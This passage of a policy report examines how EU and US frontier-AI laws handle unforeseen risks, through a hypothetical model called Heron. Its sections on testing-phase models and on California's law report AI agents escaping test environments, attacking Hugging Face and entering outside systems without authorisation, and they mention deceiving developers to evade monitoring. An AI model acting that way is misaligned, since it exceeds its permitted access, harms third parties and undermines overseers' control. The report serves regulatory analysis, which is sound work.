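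Measure 3.2 of the Code requires open-ended testing to improve a company's understanding of each risk it has already identified. The stated aims include finding "unexpected behaviours" and "emergent properties", but the duty is aimed at new instances of listed dangers, and a new kind of danger would turn up only by luck. For example, testers exploring Heron's hacking ability may find a kind of attack that nobody has described before, but they haven't been told to explore drug orders. A company could run broader tests, and anything it found would belong in its next list of risks, but the Code doesn't clearly require it to do so.

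A company's foresight also matters when it treats a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one. For each risk, the company must not foresee any materially different scenario. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, except for minor gains that add no material risk. There must be no other known reason to expect a material increase in risk. If the model meets these conditions, the company does not need outside evaluators for that risk before or after release.

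This exemption removes the people most likely to notice what the company has missed. The older model may not have gone through the Code's assessment either, since the comparison can be with a model that was on the market before the chapter appeared, if nothing suggests that its risks are unacceptable. But a new flagship model will usually fail the second condition because it scores higher than its predecessor. The exemption is probably more useful for smaller and cheaper versions, where surprises are less likely, though new training methods could still introduce unfamiliar behavior.

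Other parts of the chapter don't depend as much on a complete list. The company has to add to the list as it learns from incidents, monitoring and the AI Office. To send useful warnings, the AI Office needs people who follow the latest research. The chairs complained in 2025 that this was "nobody's job" there and asked for a dedicated foresight unit. Uuk reports that by November 2026 the Office was at least presenting its advisers with a review of new capabilities, incidents and progress in automating AI research.

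The safety margin also makes some allowance for surprises. The company must consider that tests may understate a model's ability, that the ability may grow, and that safeguards may fail. The accuracy of similar assessments in the past is relevant, so a company that has repeatedly underestimated its models should leave more room. However, the margin applies only to the limits set for identified risks, so a wide margin for cyberattacks does not cover drug orders. The company must also judge the overall systemic risk. This could in principle include an allowance for risks it has not identified, but the chapter gives no method for estimating one.

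The recitals to the chapter also invoke the precautionary principle, the idea that incomplete scientific evidence is no reason to put off protection. The one practical conclusion they draw from it is that companies should project current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. For Heron, that might mean asking what would happen if ten times as many pharmacies used it. Asking this might well lead someone to the shortage. Projecting trends is a way to improve the list of risks, but the recitals don't call for a company to hold a model back because the list may be incomplete.

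Monitoring and incident reporting offer the best chance of catching a danger missing from the list. The reporting duty depends on the harm, so a death counts even if the company had no scenario for it. If Heron's orders left hospitals without a drug and patients died, the company would have 10 days to report the deaths after learning of the model's role. The company might take months to learn of that role, since each hospital would see only its own orders.

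Protection against theft and gradual release both work without a description of the danger. The Code requires protection against theft, but it offers gradual release only as an example of a possible safeguard. Its requirements are fairly demanding for dangers that somebody has named. For a new kind of danger, it relies mainly on the company to imagine the danger before release or notice it afterwards.

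### Models still in testing

The first incidents to test the law happened before the models were released. In July 2026 agents running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

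The Code already listed these dangers, loss of control and cyber offence, and called for sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments, around unreleased models. The disagreement is about whether the Act covers a model before its release. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, a definition that fits poorly when a model has escaped.

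*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express) reports that four members of the European Parliament concluded that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. The Commission rejects this conclusion. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. The Commission also told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.

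The Code supports the Commission on this point, since its signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout development, but it is voluntary and cannot widen the law. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product reaches the market, and that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing.

The two positions might be compatible for a model that its developer later releases, because the duties could then cover its development as well. The Commission's case looks weaker for a model that its developer never releases. This matters for unforeseen risks because developers often first see what a new model does during testing. If the exclusion applies, the AI Office may have no right to learn about unexpected behaviour until the model is on the market.

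The remedies also work best for released products. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could respond to a market restriction by shutting down one model and using another. He suggested that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider fixes the problem.

### Enforcement since August 2026

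The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with a longer transition for models already on the market. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information and documents, evaluate a model itself and order corrective measures. On 11 September 2026, Regnier said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

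Most leading developers have signed the Code. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI, which she calls X, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta did not sign the Code, but the Act still applies to it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August. One set of requests went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and summaries of training data. According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies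 received the copyright requests, but press reports give that number for both sets combined.

Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel in October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin.

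On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies further questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Uuk adds that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that the companies had been filing incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This seriously weakens the reporting system, because its deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of an incident.

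The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

Euronews described the Commission as investigating the two companies in October. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, telling ECO and other Portuguese newspapers that requests for information always come first and that opening investigations was also possible. The Commission was still gathering information in late November, and it does not appear to have fined a provider or restricted a model under these rules by early December 2026.

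Checking the answers will require staff and access to the models. In July the AI Office had 145 employees, 38 of them in its AI safety team. The chairs of the safety chapter had wanted 100 in that team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the 2027 budget. Access can be difficult to get even for a regulator with legal powers. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export-control orders, and an EU official told the news agency AFP that this could happen again.

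In November, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers report. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies themselves declare, for example about computing power and test results. In Heron's case, the company would have written the list of risks, set the limits and judged its own results. An official who reads only the Model Report can check the company's reasoning, but would struggle to notice a danger it left out.

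## Disclosure laws in the United States and voluntary testing by governments

Three American states have chosen a lighter approach than the EU. Their laws require developers to publish how they assess severe risks and to report what goes wrong, but let developers choose the tests. California passed the first, SB 53, in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and, in March 2026, signed amendments that repeat many of California's provisions word for word (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

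The other two states copied much of California's law, so California's experience with it matters outside the state. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance around the world.

### Which models and which risks

All three laws apply to "frontier models", which they define as foundation models trained using more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's, and the count includes computing power used for later fine-tuning. Companies that only use or build on someone else's model have no duties under New York's version, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", defined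 as those whose revenues, including affiliated companies', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The laws concentrate on "catastrophic risk". A risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is "foreseeable and material".
- The model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage.
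- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

In keeping with the 2023 white paper, the definition leaves out information that is already publicly available in much the same form elsewhere.

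New York's original bill covered a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as narrower than California's wording. The change to "foreseeable" probably widened New York's law, because a developer can foresee many harms that it considers improbable. None of the three laws defines "foreseeable", but courts will probably read it much like "reasonably foreseeable" in the EU's Act.

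The closed list of things the model must do for a risk to be covered is a bigger obstacle than foreseeability. Suppose that 60 patients die in a drug shortage because copies of Heron, the hypothetical model, order drugs too early. Ordering drugs is neither help with a weapon nor a cyberattack, and if the copies did what the pharmacies had asked, they did not evade anyone's control. The company would therefore have no duty under these laws to assess the risk, even if it had foreseen every detail. In the EU, such a duty could at least arise under the heading of public health.

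The definition also excludes some familiar dangers. If a criminal gang directs Heron's attack on a hospital network step by step, the attack does not count as an unsupervised cyberattack, because a human is supervising it. The single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds up slowly across many users, such as the distress among Replika users.

With a short list, a company can tell fairly easily what it has to assess, and an attorney general can tell whether it has done so. The California legislature said it wanted more transparency, and acknowledged that safety would depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the "foreseeable risks". It added that models from smaller companies might become dangerous later and require more legislation.

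### What developers must publish

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The developer must review the framework at least once a year, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

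Unlike the EU's Code, the laws set no minimum standard for the tests. California requires only that the company describe how it "approaches" each subject. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which is firmer wording but still lets the company choose the method. A company might satisfy either law by committing to one day of outside testing in its framework.

In California, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Public commitments therefore carry more weight than they did when companies published them voluntarily, but companies also have a reason to promise less. A company that commits to ten tests and runs eight has broken the law, but it might have complied if it had promised only "appropriate testing".

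When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The basic report lists the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Readers probably learn little from the "intended uses" of a model that answers almost any request. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders took part. Illinois wants these summaries in a machine-readable format so that others can check the claims more easily.

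Developers may remove details from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Some duties also apply to models that a company uses only internally. Every three months by default, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could give officials early information about a model that the public has never seen, although the company still decides how to assess it.

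New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Developers renew it every two years in New York, under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), and every year in Illinois. The statement contains nothing about a model's dangers, but officials can use it to find whom to contact with an urgent question.

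### Reporting incidents

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident". The term covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

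The main differences between the three laws concern deadlines, employees and audits:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
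| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | None of its own | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| First official summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

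The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois also begin earlier. They start when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it can't wait for a full investigation before reporting. This makes early reports less complete, and all three states let developers amend them.

The second kind of incident covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which must by definition be foreseeable. A company could therefore argue that this part of the definition doesn't apply to a disaster nobody could have foreseen. A regulator would probably answer that unsupervised cyberattacks, for example, are foreseeable in general even if a particular attack was not. This problem doesn't arise under the rules on stolen weights and loss of control, because they depend on injury and not on whether anyone expected it.

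In California and Illinois, the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report but would not face these fines.

### The attack that California's law missed

SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), even though the attack involved a Californian company, an advanced model and behaviour that alarmed governments. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called this gap a mistake. The governor had earlier vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047.

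The likely explanation is the definition of an incident. Loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone, and the break-in at a software company injured nobody. The damage would have had to exceed $1 billion to count as the materialisation of a catastrophic risk. The rule on deception might have applied if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, but attacking another company is not in itself enough.

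In the EU, the dispute over this attack is about whether the law covers unreleased models. California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use, so the severity of harm it requires was a bigger obstacle to applying it than the model's stage of development. The law requires developers to report very few near misses, although a near miss can reveal as much about a model as an accident does.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover conduct much like the July attack. It would also be a typical change to a law that lists specific dangers, with the legislature adding a new one after someone observes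 it. New York can respond faster because its Department of Financial Services can adopt rules as needed, a general power that California's emergency office lacks. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions each year, but these definitions concern which models and developers the law covers.

### Employees who raise the alarm

An employee may notice a danger that the company's published assessment leaves out. California and Illinois protect workers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such a worker for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Illinois also protects reports to its emergency management agency.

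Large developers must also give employees an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made a report every month, and inform officers and directors of reports at least once a quarter. If an employee in California sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

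The protection is strongest for dangers the law already names. An engineer who worried that Heron might cause a drug shortage could not rely on the "catastrophic risk" provision, because the danger fits none of its categories. She would need to show a violation of the law or depend on general employment law. The special protection also does not cover staff outside risk work, such as a customer-support worker who spots a pattern in hundreds of complaints, though California preserves those employees' existing right to report violations. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

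### Audits in Illinois

Only Illinois requires an outside audit. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result.

The auditor receives all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the company may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The audit report states whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures from the rules and assesses the company's internal controls. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

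In this compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company has published the required documents, followed its framework and told the truth about it, but has no duty to test the model for dangers. If Heron's developer never thought of drug orders and so left them out of its framework, the auditor can correctly report full compliance. Audits make it harder for a company to claim it ran tests that it didn't, but they do little to find new kinds of risk.

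California considered a similar rule. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not include this requirement.

Two other California bills from 2025 addressed who should do such checking. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and offered certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Certification could go further than Illinois' audit if the private bodies tested models themselves. But developers would choose their certifier, which might reward the less demanding ones.

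### Federal pressure on the state laws

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments, including the White House accord of September 2026, and has opposed some state regulation. An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws prime targets for such challenges. The administration's later policy framework also calls for federal law to override state rules on AI development.

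The states have prepared for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and all three state laws allow developers to meet some or all of their duties by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. Illinois has the strictest condition, because the federal standard must also require independent audits. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, the three definitions of catastrophic risk are virtually identical, so Congress could adopt the common version with little extra work for companies. Doing so would also bring the definition's closed list of dangers into federal law.

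### Testing by government institutes

Governments can also look for dangers themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, test leading models by agreement with their developers. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release.

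Late that year the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published a report on each. Both reports covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the one on Claude also examined how well its safeguards resisted jailbreaks. The testers had limited time and resources. Because these experts checked for dangers that governments had already chosen, the tests were better suited to finding new instances of those risks than new kinds of risk.

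Voluntary testing lets government officials run their own experiments instead of reading a company's published summary. Officials may also have classified knowledge about weapons that the company lacks. If they find a problem early enough, the developer can fix it before releasing the model.

The arrangement's weakness is that it depends on the developer's consent. A developer can offer access late, restrict it or refuse it. An institute that wants to test a developer's next model also has a reason to be careful about what it publishes on the current one. In May 2024 the British institute released results for five publicly available models but identified them only by colours, so readers could learn what models of that time could do but not which company had the most problems to fix.

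### How disclosure could reveal an unforeseen risk

Publishing a framework or report does not by itself uncover new dangers. The hope is that many outsiders will together know more than the developer, and they could use what it discloses in four main ways.

People outside the company can read the developer's assessment and may notice risks the developer missed. A hospital pharmacist reading Heron's published list of risks, for example, might notice that it omits drug supplies. This depends on someone with the relevant knowledge reading the document. The American laws make such a discovery less likely, because there is no reason for an assessment of catastrophic risk to cover ordinary pharmacy work.

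Published test reports make it possible to compare companies. If one developer reports that its model placed unrequested orders in a test and another has never run such a test, the second has a reason to try it. Comparisons work best when reports describe failures in detail and in similar terms, but the state laws require only summaries, and each company chooses its own tests and thresholds.

Outside evaluators can test the released model and check the developer's claims. If they know which abilities the developer examined, they can spend their time on the others. They still need access to the model, which the state laws, unlike the EU's Code, do not guarantee them.

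State agencies can pool incident reports. A hospital that runs short of a drug will probably blame its supplier, but an official who receives similar reports from 30 hospitals may look for a common cause. All three states must accept reports from the public as well as from developers, which helps because a patient or pharmacist may notice harm before the developer does. But agencies are required to review only the developers' reports and may ignore the public's.

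Government agencies will have to do most of the pooling of incident reports, because the reports are exempt from the states' public-records laws and the yearly summaries contain only anonymous, combined information. There are good reasons for this secrecy. A detailed account of a security flaw would help attackers, and a company that fears publicity may write less candidly. But a researcher who reads that four incidents occurred cannot tell whether they involved the same model. The three agencies may pass reports to other authorities but don't have to, so four reports about one fault could end up in different offices.

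### Evidence so far

Before these laws took effect, voluntary disclosure was patchy. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score developers on how much they disclose, gave them an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so the two averages are not fully comparable. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models and with what effects. The lack of information about use and its effects is the most serious gap for unforeseen risks, because some dangers appear only when people use a model.

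These scores predate SB 53, so they can serve as a baseline for judging it. They cannot show whether greater openness would have prevented any harm, because they measure how much a company discloses and not how readers use the information.

The first official evidence about SB 53 will come from California's summaries of incidents and of employees' reports, which are due from 1 January 2027. A low number of reported incidents would be hard to interpret. It could mean that serious incidents are rare, that developers are not noticing them, or that most troubling events fall below the law's threshold, as the Hugging Face attack did.

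Information can take months to reach a government. In Australia, an online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June 2026. OpenAI knew of the access in August, and the report reached the government on 10 September.

One to three months passed before the company knew about the incident. Better monitoring might have shortened this period, but no reporting deadline in the American laws would have, because each begins only when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened.

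The government heard 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out, depending on when in August that was. If OpenAI learned on 31 August, a report on 10 September would have met California's 15-day limit but missed the 72-hour limit by a week. If it learned on 1 August, the report would have been 25 days late even under California's limit.

The American deadlines might not have applied, because access to a portal is a critical safety incident only if it causes physical injury, involves a kind of deception the laws cover, or does harm on a catastrophic scale. A report under these laws would ordinarily go to an American state agency, which may forward it but has no duty to tell the foreign government whose system was affected.

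## The case for regulating uses and learning after release

The EU and American laws put duties on the company that trains a model, partly because nobody can list everything people might do with it. Some critics argue from the same fact that the law should mainly govern how people use models, because a developer that cannot know the settings in which its model will be used cannot judge whether it is safe. A related argument is that many surprises come to light only through use, so society should release models in stages, watch what happens, and get better at correcting mistakes and limiting damage.

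Engineers already assess most other products in their context of use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. For a self-driving car, the context includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. "Upstream" safety covers issues that aren't specific to one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Most of the duties that the AI Act and the American state laws place on developers concern upstream safety.

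### The same email from two people

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that most questions about a model's safety have no answer without a specified context. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or file.

Suppose someone asks a model to write a short, friendly email telling Dana in accounts that a deadline has moved and that she must open the attached schedule before noon. This is ordinary office work if the request comes from Dana's manager, but the same email is part of a crime if a thief requests it and attaches a program that steals passwords. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model never receives.

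A model cannot refuse to write such emails for the thief without also refusing the manager. Training it to infer users' intentions would not help much, because honest users vastly outnumber thieves. Suppose that one request in 10,000 comes from a thief, and that the model correctly flags 99% of thieves but wrongly flags 1% of honest users. It would refuse about 100 honest users for every thief. A real model would probably do worse, since it would have only the wording of the request to judge by.

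Dana's employer is in a better position because its mail system can scan the attachment and compare any links with a list of known malicious sites. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, where attackers try to use its output.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim. They think models should refuse to produce material that is harmful whoever asks for it, such as sexual images of children. They also think the argument is weaker for accidents and some other failures that don't involve misuse. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply published that May, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. The disagreement is fairly small, because Narayanan and Kapoor also see some value in work on the model.

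Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also allows for duties on the company that runs the model. The model may receive only one request, but the company can examine an account's whole history, where a user who writes to 300 accounts departments looks different from a manager who writes to one. They think identifying misuse afterwards in this way is far easier than building safety into the model. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

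### The SB 1047 veto and the AI Act's extra tier

Gavin Newsom, the governor of California and a prominent supporter of the context argument, vetoed the state's SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. It would also have required developers to be able to turn those models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

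In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems, regardless of whether they worked in high-risk environments, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. On his reading, the rules would cover a large model that sorted holiday photographs but not a small model used in a power station. He also feared that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models would give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

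The point about high-risk environments supports regulating uses, but the one about small models could equally support testing more models. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted any rule to rest on evidence. He cited more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous 30 days to regulate "specific, known risks". Such laws are easier to justify with evidence, but they aren't designed for a danger nobody has identified. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by training compute but relies mainly on disclosure, so he evidently accepted some rules aimed at large models.

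In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) makes a legal version of the context argument. The AI Act was designed to impose heavier duties on riskier uses. Carey argues that its chapter on general-purpose models abandons this proportionality because it classifies models only as having systemic risk or not.

Carey also finds a gap between the rules for models and those for the products built on them. A model can do nothing until someone builds it into a working system. Yet a company that builds a general-purpose system on a model with systemic risk has mainly transparency duties, unless the system has a listed high-risk use. The closest scrutiny under the law therefore falls on a component, and the product that does the harm may get too little. Carey worries, too, that developers will concentrate on risks that engineers can measure. In a draft of the Code of Practice, risks to fundamental rights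 had moved from the list that developers had to assess to one that they only had to consider.

Carey nevertheless considers regulation of general-purpose AI essential. The Act kept its rules for particular uses when it added the new chapter, which weakens the charge that it abandons proportionality. A recruitment tool built on a large model can therefore come under both sets of rules once they all apply.

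### What rules for uses can reach

A sector regulator may prevent a harm that the model's developer never imagined, such as the drug shortage in the Heron example. Suppose a pharmacy regulator required a pharmacist to approve any order more than twice the usual size. That rule might prevent the shortage even if the regulator knew nothing about Heron, and it would work just as well for orders placed by a panicked human buyer.

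Anderljung and colleagues object that rules for known users do not bind a saboteur, who can act without a regulator's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that many defences work without the attacker's cooperation. Mail systems can filter messages from anyone, and companies that make DNA to order can screen every request for dangerous sequences. This is a good answer when defenders know which route an attack will take, but a new kind of attack may take a route that nobody is guarding.

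Lists of uses have gaps, just as developers' lists of hazards do. Replika users' distress fitted none of the high-risk areas in the Act's first draft. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that a heading such as "insurance" covers both a program that decides claims and one that only reads scanned forms, and that people will invent tasks the headings don't anticipate.

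Regulating uses brings in more people who might notice overlooked risks, though it doesn't eliminate unforeseen risk. A pharmacy regulator, for example, knows how drug shortages begin, which a model developer probably doesn't know.

### Control before and after the facts are known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the central difficulty with learning from use. When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but society doesn't know enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time those harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended choosing options that let people discover mistakes quickly and correct them easily and cheaply.

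This dilemma is just as much a problem for simply waiting as for early rules based on guesses. Staged release is meant to let developers learn about a model while it is still easy to control. OpenAI used it in 2019 for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, publishing the smallest of four versions in February and the full model in November. Developers who favour the practice argue that mistakes do less damage while a model has few users, and that each stage gives them evidence and everyone else time to adapt. The argument also suits companies that want to start selling, and the stages protect people only if a company is willing to stop between them.

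Some surprises appear late because they are too rare to show up reliably in a smaller trial. If a model fails dangerously once in a million conversations, a trial with 10,000 people who each hold ten conversations has only about a 10% chance of producing such a failure. If a million people do the same, about ten failures are likely. A wide release therefore reveals the problem, but some people may already have been harmed. A staged release is most useful for failures that are common enough to appear early or mild enough for society to tolerate a few.

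In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss four ways to govern a new technology, as distinguished by Marchant and Stevens: risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience. The first two come before any harm, while the other two deal mainly with harm that occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Marchant and Stevens that risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly, because it is hard to establish a system's risks before people use it. Liability suits AI better, but victims may struggle to prove what caused their loss. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb a shock and keep working.

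They also expect organisations to adopt AI cautiously. A robot that broke traffic laws on an errand to buy paperclips would never get a more important job, because its owners would shut it down and redesign it. If this expectation is right, ordinary business caution already works as a kind of staged release.

This reasoning depends on early failures staying small and harming few outsiders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, and customer monitoring and rules on use can both start too late for such cases. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that similar incidents could go unreported. Korzekwa's *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023) criticized many policy proposals for failing to face the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely.

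### The comparison with medicines

Much can remain unknown about a medicine even after careful testing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally required at least two adequate and well-controlled trials before it approves a drug, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. But most of the main trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to an article in The Hospitalist about research by Dr Ross and his colleagues. Such a trial will usually miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 or appears only after two years.

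Ross and his colleagues examined all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and followed them until February 2017. Fricker summarises the main results for the cancer news site ecancer. The team counted 123 safety events after approval: 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), 59 safety announcements and three withdrawals. Within ten years of approval, about 31% of the medicines had at least one such event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

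The rate was higher, at 69%, for cancer drugs that went through a faster procedure called accelerated approval. Of 52 such drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, 36 later had a safety action, and the median time to the first was 2.2 years, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*. That study also counted less serious warnings, so its rate is not directly comparable with the 31%.

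These results support monitoring products after release, but not releasing them untested. All 222 medicines had passed the FDA's review, and the study could not count the harm that the FDA had prevented by keeping other drugs off the market. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* also cites studies that link faster approval with more safety events later. Drugs approved faster may differ from others in ways that explain part of this link, but the link gives no reason to think that monitoring can replace testing.

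The comparison between drug trials and AI testing has weaknesses. A trial tests a drug for a particular illness at a particular dose, but a general-purpose model has no such limits on its use. A model can also gain abilities after release when someone connects it to a new tool, while an approved drug stays chemically the same.

Most of the FDA's corrections were warnings, which work because doctors want to avoid harming their patients. A public warning that a model is good at finding security holes would also show attackers which model to use. A four-year delay would also be far too long for AI, since developers often replace their models within months.

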